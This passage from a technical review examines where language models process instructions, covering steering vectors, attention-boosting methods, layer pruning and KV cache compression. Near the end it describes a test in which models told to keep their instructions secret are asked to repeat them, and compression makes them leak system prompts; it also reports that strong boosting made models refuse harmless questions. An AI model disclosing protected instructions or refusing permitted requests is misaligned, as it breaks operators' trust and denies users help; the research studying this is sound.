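How well steering works also depends on the behaviour being steered. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Tan and colleagues, who found that steering vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts. How well a behaviour could be steered correlated strongly between Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B, which suggested that it depended mainly on the dataset. Tan and colleagues tested only these two models, so they had little chance to see the variation that Da Silva and colleagues found.

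Steering vectors from different datasets can point in similar directions and still fail to change a model's behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that steering changed the behaviour of Gemma 3 12B but not of Qwen 3.5 9B, even though Qwen's vectors from different datasets were moderately similar, with cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64.

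### What the best layer for steering means

Even where steering at a middle layer works reliably, the instruction may not normally act there. For a small push, the effect on the final state $h_L$ is approximately

$$\Delta h_L\approx\alpha\,J_\ell\,v_\ell$$

where $J_\ell$ is a matrix that describes how the layers above $\ell$ transform a small change. The effect depends on both the quality of the vector $v_\ell$ and what those layers do to it.

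This gives steering much the same bias towards intermediate layers as patching the end of an instruction. A vector from the lowest layers may contain little of the instruction, and the many layers above may overwrite even one that contains more. A vector added late has few layers left to act on it. At the very top, $J_\ell$ leaves the vector unchanged, so the vector can only make certain words more likely. That may be enough to produce capital letters, but not an answer that must follow a rule about its content. Steering would therefore tend to work best in the middle layers, even if following the instruction normally involved many layers.

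Steering also bypasses attention to the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues added their vectors at every token, whereas in normal use a model must retrieve the requested language from the instruction for each new token. A model that responds well to the vector might still fail at that retrieval.

A better test of normal use would leave the instruction in the prompt and remove its direction from the states in one layer at a time. If $u_\ell$ has length 1, the change is

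$$h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell-(h_\ell\cdot u_\ell)\,u_\ell$$

If the replies were no longer in French but remained fluent and accurate, that would mean the model needs that direction at that depth to follow the instruction. If they stayed in French, the model might have another copy of the instruction, or later layers might attend to the system prompt again and restore what the researcher removed.

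## Strengthening attention to instructions while the model runs

Steering adds information about an instruction to the residual stream. Researchers can instead make the model's attention heads attend more strongly to the instruction in the prompt. If models fail to follow instructions because they attend to them too weakly, this should restore compliance. It often does, but too strong a boost can make a model follow a formatting rule but get the task wrong.

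### Three ways to raise attention

Like split-softmax, the methods below change how a head divides its attention between the instruction and everything else. They differ in which heads they change and by how much.

Zhang and colleagues introduced PASTA in 2023. It starts with a search that boosts one head at a time on example tasks and keeps the heads that improve performance most. In those heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weight of every token outside the instruction by a factor $\alpha$, usually 0.01, and rescales the attention weights to sum to 1. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2026) points out that the search can take thousands of runs for each combination of model and task.

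Their own method, SpotLight, needs no search. In every head and at every position, it measures the instruction's share of attention, $\psi$, and compares it with a target $\tau$, such as 10 percent. It adds $\log(\tau/\psi)$ to the score of each instruction token only if the share is below the target.

InstABoost, the method in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, adds the same constant $B$ to the attention score of every instruction token, in every head and layer.

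The instruction's new share under each method is

$$\psi_{\text{PASTA}}=\frac{\psi}{\psi+\alpha(1-\psi)},\qquad \psi_{\text{SpotLight}}=\frac{\tau}{1+\tau-\psi}\ \ (\psi<\tau),\qquad \psi_{\text{InstABoost}}=\frac{e^{B}\psi}{e^{B}\psi+1-\psi}$$

In the earlier dilution example, 50 instruction tokens had scores 2 above those of 4,950 other tokens and held about 7 percent of a head's attention. With $B=2$, the gap rises to 4, and since $e^4\approx 54.6$, the share becomes

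$$\frac{50\times 54.6}{50\times 54.6+4950}\approx 36\%$$

The formulas give very different results for heads that start with other shares:

| Share before | PASTA ($\alpha=0.01$) | SpotLight (target 10%) | InstABoost ($B=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.7% |
| 7% | 88% | 9.7% | 36% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% | 88% |

When a head gives the instruction too little attention, SpotLight raises that attention to just below the target. It doesn't change heads that already give the instruction enough. InstABoost has little effect on heads that barely attend to the instruction, so it mainly affects heads that already attend to it, in any layer. PASTA's usual setting is equivalent to $B=4.6$, which is much stronger but applies only to the selected heads.

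### Instructions and context as competing rules

The InstABoost paper uses an idealised model of attention, from the earlier Logicbreaks framework, to explain both the benefit and the danger of boosting. This model treats each part of the prompt as a rule with a condition and a conclusion. The cooking assistant's system prompt might contain "if a dish contains nuts, add a warning", and the user might write "if a dish is for my family, leave out warnings". The model keeps a list of facts, each true (1) or false (0). At each step, it attends to the rules whose conditions hold and adds their conclusions to the list, weighted by attention.

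Suppose that $m$ instruction rules and $k$ other rules apply. Without a boost, they all have the same score and get equal attention. A boost of $B$ gives each instruction rule $e^B$ times the attention of each competing rule. Apart from a small error term, the list $s$ becomes

$$\tilde s=s+\frac{\mu}{D}\Big(e^{B}\sum_{\text{instruction}}\beta_i+\sum_{\text{other}}\beta_j\Big),\qquad D=me^{B}+k$$

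where the $\beta$ terms are the rules' conclusions and $\mu$ is a fixed scale. A fact then counts as true if its value is at least 2/3 and false if it is at most 1/3.

Say a competing rule of strength $\kappa$ tries to erase a fact that is currently true. It has to pull the value from 1 down to 1/3, which requires

$$\frac{\mu\kappa}{D}\ge\frac23,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa\ge\frac{2D}{3\mu}$$

Because $D$ grows with $B$, boosting multiplies the strength the competing rule needs by $(me^B+k)/(m+k)$. With $B=2$, this factor is 4.2 for one rule on each side, but only 1.06 for one instruction rule and 99 others. The same bound applies to a rule that would make a false fact true. The guarantee against a rule that cancels an instruction's conclusion is weaker and can disappear when many other rules apply.

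In this framework, $k$ also grows with each generation step, because each earlier state is added to the pool as an entry that always applies. The guaranteed protection therefore shrinks over a long reply, where it is most needed.

The danger is that the boost also weakens harmless rules from the user, such as "if the recipe lists quantities, give them for six people", because the same formula divides their contribution by $D$. With one rule on each side, $B=2$ reduces the contribution of the user's rule to 24 percent of what it was. The researchers prove that the model still applies all the intended rules correctly if $\mu/D$, minus the error term, is at least 2/3. With a stronger boost, the user's rule may no longer reach this threshold, and the reply would not adjust the quantities for six people.

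These theorems assume that all applicable rules have exactly the same score and that all other rules score lower by a margin greater than $B$. No real language model is known to work this way. The framework also represents each step with a single layer of attention, so it makes no prediction about which layers to boost. In a transformer trained on synthetic logic problems, larger values of $B$ did make the instruction rules harder to override, as the theory predicts. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 percent at $B=2.5$.

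### Gains in instruction following

SpotLight with a target of 10 percent improved the IFEval scores of all seven models that Venkateswaran and Contractor tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. It raised the share of instructions followed from 55 to 62 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 61 to 67 percent for Qwen2.5 72B. With PASTA, the same two models followed 56 and 63 percent.

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports much smaller gains. In Llama 3.1 8B, with settings tuned on IFEval itself, SpotLight raised the share of instructions followed from 81.5 to 83.6 percent, and PASTA raised it to 83.4 percent. With the same SpotLight setting, the average of the prompt-level and instruction-level scores rose by 2.5 points in Qwen2.5 7B, barely changed in Qwen2.5 14B, and fell slightly in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2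 1B.

Each team used a different language model to rewrite the IFEval prompts so that the instructions were separate from the task. Llama 3.1 8B started at 55 percent in one team's tests and 81.5 percent in the other's, so the size of the gain probably depends heavily on the test setup. A model that starts at 55 percent also has more room to improve.

Venkateswaran and Contractor also tested standing instructions in five-turn conversations that began with five checkable rules. Accuracy fell by an average of 18.2 percent over the conversation without a boost and by 9.3 percent with SpotLight. SpotLight keeps the instructions' share of attention at 9 percent or more in every head throughout the conversation, so the remaining decline can't come from attention falling below that level, though heads that started with a larger share could still lose some of it. Repeating the rules at every turn,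 which needs no access to the model's internals, reduced the unboosted decline from about 20 percent to about 5 percent in the two models where they tried it.

The InstABoost researchers used instructions that shape a single reply, such as "Respond to the following question as if you are feeling sadness". The table gives the percentage of successful replies from Llama-3-8B:

| Task | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
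|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express one of six emotions | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Answer as if seeking power or wealth | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Complete a toxic text politely | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Answer factual questions correctly | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |

Boosting helped most when the instruction asked for something the model would not otherwise do. An instruction to answer correctly adds little to a factual question, and more attention to that instruction can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. Results also varied between models and between similar tasks. In Gemma 7B, InstABoost raised the success rate from 38 to 84 percent when the model had to answer open questions as if seeking wealth, but left it at about 35 percent when the goal was power.

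Boosting attention also helps with text other than instructions. Venkateswaran and Contractor used SpotLight to highlight the two relevant facts among ten paragraphs, and the share of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered exactly right rose from 54 to 59 percent. Boosting seems to increase the influence of any useful text, so its success with instructions doesn't show that models use a special mechanism to process them.

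### What too much boosting costs

The theory's warning about neglected context has a clear counterpart in practice. Kang and Kim gave Llama 3.1 8B school-level maths problems with rules about the format of the answer, and boosted only the rules:

| Method | Format correct (%) | Answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No boost | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| SpotLight, target 10% | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| SpotLight, target 30% | 98.8 | 38.0 |
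| PASTA, $\alpha=0.1$ | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| PASTA, $\alpha=0.01$ | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9 | 87.1 |

Kang and Kim call a target of 30 percent SpotLight's official setting, although Venkateswaran and Contractor used 10 percent in their main experiments. At 30 percent, the model followed the format almost perfectly but got fewer than half as many answers right. This drop in accuracy adds causal evidence to Qi and colleagues' finding that models attend more to constraints when they fail a problem. Ordinary worked examples achieved the same compliance as the strongest attention boosts and also improved maths accuracy.

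The two teams got different results on how much the target affects IFEval scores. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that scores stayed fairly stable as they raised the target, while Kang and Kim measured a drop from 83.6 percent at a target of 10 percent to 71.3 percent at a target of 30 percent.

Strong boosts can also make a model apply a rule to cases it was not meant for. Venkateswaran and Contractor wrote a system prompt that listed forbidden topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to questions about them. As they raised SpotLight's target, the models obeyed the rule more often but also declined more harmless questions that sounded dangerous. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B declined every harmless question.

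In the emotion tests, the damage appeared as irrelevant answers. When Llama-3-8B was asked how it defines art while feeling sad, it gave a mournful but relevant answer with SpotLight's target at 20 percent, but described only its sadness at 40 percent. InstABoost still produced a relevant answer when it multiplied the instruction's weight by 19 ($B\approx 2.9$), though the prose became less fluent. Across the sadness questions, average fluency on a scale from 0 to 2 was 1.82 with the instruction alone, 1.48 with InstABoost and 1.04 with SpotLight. The tuning procedure allowed this loss of fluency because it maximised success as long as average fluency stayed at 1 or above.

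*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* attributes SpotLight's irrelevant answers to too little attention being left for the question. The formulas make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. With a target of 40 percent, no head that SpotLight changes gives the instruction more than 40 percent of its attention, whereas InstABoost's factor of 19 raises a head's share from 7 to 59 percent. A likelier cause is that SpotLight raises every head's share to at least 29 percent, even in heads that normally attend to the question and hardly at all to the instruction. With the same factor of 19, InstABoost raises a share of 0.1 percent to only 1.9 percent.

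Kang and Kim's own method, DIRECTER, is meant to prevent such damage by checking each token as the model generates it. It multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100 and finds the altered model's most likely next token. DIRECTER accepts this token if the unaltered model gives it at least half the probability of the unaltered model's own most likely token. Otherwise, it halves the number of altered layers and tries again, and if every attempt fails, it uses the unaltered model's prediction. On the maths problems, it got 99.1 percent of formats and 86.9 percent of answers right.

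On IFEval, DIRECTER raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 77.5 to 81.8. It can change a token only where the unaltered model gave the alternative a fairly high probability, so some failures to follow instructions must depend on close choices between tokens. However, scaling the keys of random prompt tokens instead also raised the score, to 79.2. About 40 percent of the gain may therefore be unrelated to attention to the instruction, although this share is uncertain because the random runs varied by about 1 point.

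### Where the extra attention comes from

Any increase in attention to the instruction takes attention from other tokens. InstABoost shrinks all their weights by the same factor, so each token loses attention in proportion to what it had. Suppose a head gives 7 percent of its attention to the instruction, 13 percent to the user's question and 80 percent to an attention sink. With $B=2$, the instruction gains 29 percentage points, of which 25 come from the sink and 4 from the question.

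In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) measured where boosted attention came from in Ultravox, a model that adds audio input to Llama 3.1 8B. Each recording had six speakers, and the model had to describe what one of them talked about. It described the right speaker in 8 percent of trials. Das then selected 100 heads and changed their attention scores, adding $B$ for the chosen speaker's tokens and subtracting $B$ for the other five speakers' tokens. With $B=5$, the model described the chosen speaker in 98.7 percent of trials.

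At $B=2$, 82 percent of the extra attention came from the other speakers. At $B=5$, only 17 percent did, while 42 percent came from the text of the prompt and 41 percent from the attention sink. The subtraction had removed almost all attention to the other speakers, so further gains had to come from elsewhere.

This experiment tested the choice of a speaker, not whether a model follows an instruction, and the methods for instructions don't subtract anything from competing text. Still, it suggests another way boosting could do harm. A head that keeps most of its attention on a sink may normally add little to the residual stream. If a boost takes most of that attention away from the sink, the head could write far more of the instruction's content than it ever does in a normal run, even if the question keeps most of the attention it was receiving.

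### Which layers need the boost

None of these experiments compares boosting only the middle layers with boosting all layers. InstABoost always boosts every layer. Venkateswaran and Contractor ran the closest test, using IFEval to measure the effect of boosting only some heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, they boosted either all 32 heads in one layer or one head in each of the 32 layers. Boosting a single layer gave erratic results, often worse than no boost. Boosting one head per layer did better than no boost, and boosting every head in every layer did best. Granite 3.1 8B, which has 40 layers, showed a similar pattern.

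Both of the smaller boosts changed 32 heads in Llama. Heads with the same number in different layers have no known function in common, so spreading the boost over many layers seems to matter more than which heads it includes. This is evidence against a single decisive layer, but it doesn't show whether boosting layers 8 to 24 would work as well as boosting all 32 layers.

Kang and Kim found almost the opposite when they fixed the number of altered layers in DIRECTER. Altering one or two layers helped slightly, but altering many more sharply reduced performance. The strength of the change probably explains the difference. Multiplying a key by 100 also multiplies its attention score by 100, which is a drastic change in any layer. SpotLight only raises a low share of attention to about 10 percent. A fair comparison between middle layers and all layers therefore needs to tune the strength separately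 for each. Kang and Kim also chose layers by how much altering them disturbed the rest of the model, not by depth.

In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer an indirect reason to boost the middle and later layers. They measured how much a token's key changed when the question in the prompt made that token relevant. In Qwen3 models of several sizes, the largest changes were in the middle-to-late layers. Their method, SEKA, boosts only heads where the change exceeds a threshold. But they measured this on passages that answer a question, so the heads that matter for a rule about format or language could be elsewhere.

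Das boosted two sets of 100 attention heads in Ultravox. Boosting heads whose attention followed the speaker in question, at an average depth of layer 23 of 32, produced the chosen description in 99.0 percent of trials. Boosting the heads that gave that speaker the most attention, at an average depth of layer 6, did so in 1.7 percent. Das chose the two sets by different criteria, so depth may not explain the difference. Das also boosted ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the successful set. These produced the chosen description in 0.7 to 66.3 percent of trials, depending on the set, so boosting heads at the right depth is not enough on its own.

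## Whether removing layers or cached instructions harms instruction following most

The boldest claim about the middle layers is that damaging them harms instruction following more than knowledge or fluency. Engineers remove layers or shrink the KV cache to make models run faster and use less memory. Their experiments show which abilities models lose as a result, but few of them included tests of instruction following.

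### Measuring disproportionate harm

Removing layers or cached instructions harms instruction following disproportionately if the model loses a larger share of that ability than of a control ability, such as answering knowledge questions. In a made-up example, removing some middle layers lowers instruction following from 80 to 48 percent and accuracy on four-choice knowledge questions from 60 to 54 percent. The model seems to have lost 40 percent of its instruction following and 10 percent of its knowledge.

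The second loss is larger than it looks. A model that knows nothing still gets 25 percent of four-choice questions right by guessing, so only the 35 points above that level reflect knowledge. Losing 6 of those 35 points is a loss of 17 percent. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the scores before and after the damage and $c$ is the score from chance alone, the corrected loss is

$$L=\frac{s_0-s_1}{s_0-c}$$

The gap $G=L_{\text{instructions}}-L_{\text{control}}$ is then 23 percentage points instead of 30.

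Even a large gap doesn't show that the middle layers are special. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that removing the same number of late layers lowers instruction following from 80 to 56 percent and knowledge from 60 to 57.5 percent. The losses are 30 and 7 percent, so the gap is again 23 points. Instruction following would then be fragile wherever the damage occurred. The claim about middle layers requires

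$$G_{\text{middle}}-G_{\text{late}}>0$$

Quantisation stores a model's numbers less precisely, usually in every layer, so it could reveal a gap but not which layers cause it.

Instruction-following scores also have a floor above zero, because a reply can avoid commas or stay under 100 words by accident. Stolfo and colleagues found that models met format and language instructions about 10 percent of the time without seeing them. If the floor is 10 percent, the fall from 80 to 48 is a loss of 46 percent of the score above the floor.

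### Why strict scoring and long replies exaggerate the gap

A multiple-choice test usually only requires the model to rank the right option above the others. If damage lowers the probability of that option from 90 to 50 percent, the score may not change. IFEval checks the whole reply, so a single comma can make it fail if the instruction was to use no commas.

Longer replies also give a damaged model more chances to fail. If damage raises the chance of a fatal error at each token from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, a one-token answer is hardly affected, but the chance that a 300-token reply contains no such error falls from 74 to 41 percent, a relative drop of 45 percent. Instruction following would then seem to suffer far more than knowledge, even though the damage to each token was the same.

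In *VeriCache*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2026) compressed the KV cache of Qwen3-Coder-30B to a quarter of its size. On a test of calling software functions, the model's score stayed above 75 percent of its normal level when overlapping text earned partial credit, but fell below 10 percent when every name and argument had to be exactly right. Compression changed the prediction of each token only slightly, by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.023. Over 250 tokens these differences added up to about 6, which makes the compressed model about 400 times less likely to write the same text. This accumulation matters most for exact formats, because a different text can still follow an instruction such as "Always answer in French".

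The same imbalance appears when researchers remove layers. In *POP*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) permanently removed a quarter of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B as a comparison for their own method. The model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only from 68.3 to 65.8 percent. Its score on GSM8K, school maths problems that the model solves in writing, fell from 79.7 to 0.4 percent, and its score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 68.3 to 0 percent. Comparing only IFEval and MMLU in this model might have made instruction following seem uniquely fragile, when the model would have failed almost any task with a long answer.

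Damage to a model can also make it fail an instruction that it has taken in correctly. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed layer 24 of 32 from Mistral 7B. The model still gave valid answers to maths and coding problems but then rambled. The rambling would have made it fail an instruction to stay under 100 words or end with a set sentence, even if it had read the instruction correctly. Scoring IFEval both strictly and loosely, as *Diet Your LLM* (2026) does for pruned models, helps identify minor formatting slips, but a fair control also needs answers of similar length and equally strict scoring.

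### Removing whole layers

In early experiments reported in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped a block of layers around the centre of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, widening the block step by step without retraining the model. They rescaled each score so that 0 matched guessing and 1 matched the intact model, the same correction for chance as above. Performance declined gradually as the block widened, and fastest on maths problems and science exam questions.

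Sun and colleagues found that replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did much more harm than skipping them, so these layers are not interchangeable. Running them in random order did less harm than skipping them. They didn't test instruction following. The block of layers they altered always included the centre layer, so the experiment doesn't compare losing middle layers with losing the same number of late ones.

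Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Removing certain layers, which differed between models, sharply lowered scores on maths and code. News summaries were largely unaffected. Summarising an article is a task instruction, so this suggests that few single layers are essential for recognising such an instruction.

They also gave the models 200 short sums, such as "(7 + 5) - 6", and scored only the first token of each answer, so long answers can't explain the results. Llama's accuracy fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle, which complicates the claim about instructions. If arithmetic also depends on the middle layers, the size of the gap will depend on the control. A researcher might find a large gap with factual questions but none with sums.

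### A pruned model with an instruction-following score

The most useful figures come from *From LLMs to LRMs* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which measured instruction following alongside several other abilities. The researchers started with Tülu 3 8B, an open model made by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of instructions and replies. They used four methods to choose which layers to remove, cutting a fifth of the model each time, and then retrained each pruned model on the original instruction data.

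IFEval scores fell from 74.1 percent to between 48.4 and 65.6 percent. The table shows the share of each ability that the model lost. The multiple-choice column averages seven tests with two or four options, on which guessing would score about 36 percent.

| Method for choosing layers | IFEval | Multiple choice, uncorrected | Multiple choice, corrected | Code (HumanEval) | Recalling facts (PopQA) |
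|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLEB | 20% | 10% | 19% | 20% | 47% |
| ShortGPT | 18% | 11% | 20% | 21% | 55% |
| Shortened-PPL | 35% | 13% | 25% | 49% | 27% |
| Shortened-Taylor | 11% | 7% | 14% | 4% | 48% |

The model seems to lose a much larger share of its instruction following than of its multiple-choice ability without the correction, but the two losses differ by less than 3 points for three of the four methods once it is applied. A floor of 10 percent for IFEval would raise the IFEval losses to between 13 and 40 percent, but the pattern would stay much the same.

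PopQA asks factual questions without offering answer options, and in three of the four rows the model lost far more of its ability to answer them than of its ability to follow instructions. Sun and colleagues mention an earlier pruning study with a similar result, in which retraining failed to restore performance on factual questions and long replies. These results count against the idea that removing layers generally spares knowledge and destroys instruction following.

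Shortened-PPL is the exception. It removes the layers that matter least for predicting sample text, which here came from the model's original instruction data. Even so, it caused the largest loss of instruction following of the four methods, and the smallest loss of factual recall. Layers that add little to predicting existing text may therefore still matter when the model writes its own replies. The loss on HumanEval, a programming test, was even larger, so these layers seem to matter for programming too, although HumanEval was scored by counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts worked.

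The retraining makes all these figures harder to interpret. Retraining on instructions and replies can restore a model's ability to follow instructions, but it is less likely to restore an obscure fact. When Ding and colleagues selected layers and retrained using general text or a different instruction set, the models kept simple language abilities but scored close to zero on harder tests. A pruned model's abilities thus depend partly on its retraining data. The four methods also choose layers by estimated importance instead of depth, so the scores don't compare middle layers with late ones.

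The same experiments suggest that the layers a model needs vary from token to token. IFEval scores were between 10.9 and 18.1 percent when 60 percent of the layers were permanently removed. SkipGPT instead trains the model to choose which attention and MLP parts to skip for each token. It skipped 60 percent of them on average and scored 69.7 percent. Permanently removing a layer can therefore make it look more important to instruction following than it is for most tokens.

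How well a model recovers also varies between studies. In *E³-Pruner*, Yuan, Bai and colleagues (2025) removed a quarter of the layers from Qwen3-32B and retrained it on half a billion tokens. Its score on MATH-500, a set of difficult maths problems, fell only from 96.8 to 96.0 percent. Shrestha and colleagues also removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B and retrained all its remaining weights on GSM8K problems, but its score on that test still fell from 79.3 to 51.5 percent. Yuan and colleagues used a larger model and learned which layers to remove during training, so we can infer little about the role of any particular layer from the different outcomes.

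### Removing attention but keeping the MLPs

Removing attention alone should be a better test of whether instruction following depends especially on attention. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) removed attention from the last third of Llama 2's layers without retraining. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average score on four tests fell from 58.5 to 56.8. Removing the MLPs from those layers instead lowered it to 48.2.

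The average doesn't show how results differ between tests. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing late attention lowered the MMLU score from 46.6 to 39.4 percent, while removing late MLPs lowered it only to 43.9 percent. After correction for chance, these are relative losses of 33 and 12 percent. MMLU prompts usually list lettered options and ask for a letter, so the model may need attention to connect its answer to the right letter. A knowledge test can therefore depend on reading the prompt, which makes it an imperfect control for instruction following.

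In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) cite a similar result for Mistral 7B. Its average accuracy across several tasks fell only from 0.703 to 0.697 without attention in eight layers, but fell to 0.534 without the MLPs in eight layers. They then removed attention from up to 16 layers in five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, starting with the layers where attention changed the residual stream least, which were mostly late ones.

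Removing attention from up to eight layers lowered accuracy by less than 0.06 in most cases. Removing it from 16 of Mistral's 32 layers lowered the model's accuracy on easy science questions from 0.809 to 0.592. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.500, no better than guessing. After correction for chance, accuracy fell by 39 percent on the science questions and 100 percent on the reviews.

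This is doubtful evidence that the model retains its knowledge of science but no longer follows the task. In Llama 2 7B, removing attention from one layer raised accuracy on the same film reviews from 0.623 to 0.780. The removal is unlikely to have improved the model's understanding of the reviews that much. It may instead have changed how readily the model chose one label over the other, regardless of the review's content. Tropeano and colleagues found such fluctuations mainly on tests with short labels.

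None of these studies measures instruction following. Their results could mean that a model has taken in its instructions before the late layers, but they could equally mean that it needs little attention of any kind there. A direct test would remove attention from layers 10 to 17 of 32 in one copy of a model and from layers 24 to 31 in another, then test both copies on IFEval and several controls.

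Removing less of a model could make the damage easier to interpret, since switching off attention in a single critical layer stopped translation in some of the models Sia and colleagues tested. Selecting components by function can also reveal specific effects. For example, blocking 5 percent of the attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B sharply reduced its compliance with instructions about which source to trust.

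### Skipping late layers while reading the prompt

A model first processes the prompt, filling the KV cache, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Most pruning methods remove the same layers from both stages. He, Fu and colleagues separated the stages, so their experiment is more informative about where the model processes its instructions.

To estimate how much each layer matters, they multiplied its output by a gate $g_\ell$ that is 1 when the layer works normally and 0 when it is off. They wanted to know how much turning the layer off would raise the model's prediction error $\mathcal L$. They measured this error on replies the model had generated itself, for which the first-order effect of a small change in the gate averages out to zero. The second-order effect gives

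$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(g_\ell=0)-\mathcal L(g_\ell=1)\big]\approx\frac12\,\mathbb E\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial g_\ell}\right)^2\right]$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, the late layers were very important for writing but had almost no importance for reading.

Their method, POP, therefore skips the last third of the layers while the model processes the prompt, but uses every layer while it generates the answer. The last prompt token also goes through every layer, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from that position. For the earlier prompt tokens, POP still computes keys and values in the skipped layers, using the residual stream from the last layer that ran, so the answer's tokens can attend to the prompt in every layer.

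In Llama 3.1 8B, skipping the last 10 of 32 layers in this way lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.3 to 67.4 percent, GSM8K from 79.7 to 77.3 and HumanEval from 68.3 to 64.6. The losses were small even on the tests with long, strictly scored answers, which the model with layers permanently removed had almost completely failed.

POP closely resembles Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's freezing experiment, in which earlier tokens kept the same state through the upper layers. It extends that result to newer models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers. He and colleagues tried several variants on that model, using GSM8K and HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents:

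| Change while reading the prompt | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.50 | 65.49 |
| Skip the last third of layers | 80.21 | 63.13 |
| Skip the last half | 78.54 | 34.69 |
| Skip the first third | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Skip every third layer | 56.48 | 6.81 |
| Skip the last third for the prompt's last token too | 77.33 | 11.45 |
| Skip the last third and store no keys or values there | 2.05 | 1.18 |

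The model had evidently processed a maths problem well enough by the middle layers, but it needed several more layers to process a set of documents. The position that starts the answer also needed the late layers, at least on HotpotQA. Answers there are usually short, so a wrong first word can ruin them, while it matters less in a long maths solution.

In the pasta example, this suggests that the model doesn't need to process the tokens of "Always answer in French" in the last third of its layers. It still needs those layers to process the answer's tokens, which can attend to the instruction there. The tests included short task instructions at most, so they don't show whether the same holds for a long system prompt.

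The collapse in the last row of the table shows that the late layers need something from the prompt, but it may not be the instruction. This variant hides the whole earlier prompt from those layers, including the question and the documents. It also hides the first token, which often serves as an attention sink, and removing that token can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the token's meaning. Sia and colleagues hid only the instruction and examples, and their Llama models still translated well when this text was hidden from around the middle layer onward.

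He and colleagues also examined why the skipped processing mattered so little. In the last third of Qwen3-VL's layers, the similarity between the cached values of the normal and pruned models fell as low as 0.46, where 1 means they point in the same direction, but the similarity of the attention outputs stayed above 0.96. They suggest that averaging over many tokens cancels most of the errors. Errors might cancel less for an instruction that depends on one word, because a head that attends mainly to "French" gives other tokens little weight in the average.

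### Deleting parts of the system prompt from the cache

KV cache compression keeps all the layers but removes some of the stored keys and values. The system prompt is an obvious target, since many conversations reuse the same one. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested how well Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B follow instructions under compression, using a version of IFEval that places the instructions in the system prompt.

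They compared five methods for choosing which cache entries to delete, or evict. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O, SnapKV and TOVA keep tokens that get a lot of attention, though each measures attention differently. K-Norm chooses tokens by the length of their key vectors. The compression ratio is the share of entries evicted, so a ratio of 0.7 leaves 30 percent.

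Some instructions degraded faster than others in the same prompt. With StreamingLLM, Llama 3 almost always followed language instructions at low compression ratios, even when the prompt contained several instructions, but its compliance fell quickly as the ratio rose. A language instruction such as "Always answer in French" depends heavily on the single word "French", so losing that word's cache entries may be enough to make the model stop following the instruction.

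For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues added a rule to each system prompt telling the model not to reveal its instructions. They then asked it to repeat all previous instructions and measured how much of the system prompt's other instruction appeared in the reply. When the rule came first, the model still followed the other instruction well at high ratios, but revealed more and more of its text. At very high ratios, it revealed less again because too little of the text remained to repeat.

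This happened partly because the methods evicted more of the rule than of the other instruction. Suppose a 60-token rule comes before a 40-token instruction, and the software keeps 50 entries. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so it would keep the entire instruction but only 10 tokens of the rule. Reversing the order protected the rule better but made the model worse at following the other instruction. K-Norm evicted the two parts fairly evenly but still performed poorly, and it often chose the wrong tokens to evict.

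Chen and colleagues tested two remedies, both of which keep the overall compression ratio the same. One protects the key words of the rule from eviction. The other, fair eviction, keeps the same share of each instruction:

$$\frac{b_X}{n_X}=\frac{b_Y}{n_Y}$$

where $n_X$ and $n_Y$ are the lengths of the two instructions and $b_X$ and $b_Y$ are the numbers of entries kept. In the example above, it would keep 30 tokens of the rule and 20 of the instruction.

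Each improvement reported here is the average of the gain in instruction following and the reduction in leaked text, both on a scale from 0 to 1. At ratios from 0.4 to 0.7, fair eviction improved StreamingLLM by 0.22 in Llama 3 and 0.18 in Qwen2.5, and protecting the key words improved it by 0.20 and 0.17. Most gains for the other methods were much smaller. Fair eviction improved H2O in Llama 3 by only 0.006, less than the measurement uncertainty. Both remedies also require someone to identify the separate instructions or the key words in advance.

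Compressing a system prompt by evicting parts of it from the cache should harm instruction following more than general knowledge, because that knowledge is in the model's weights, which eviction doesn't change. This would be true even if every layer contributed equally to instruction following.

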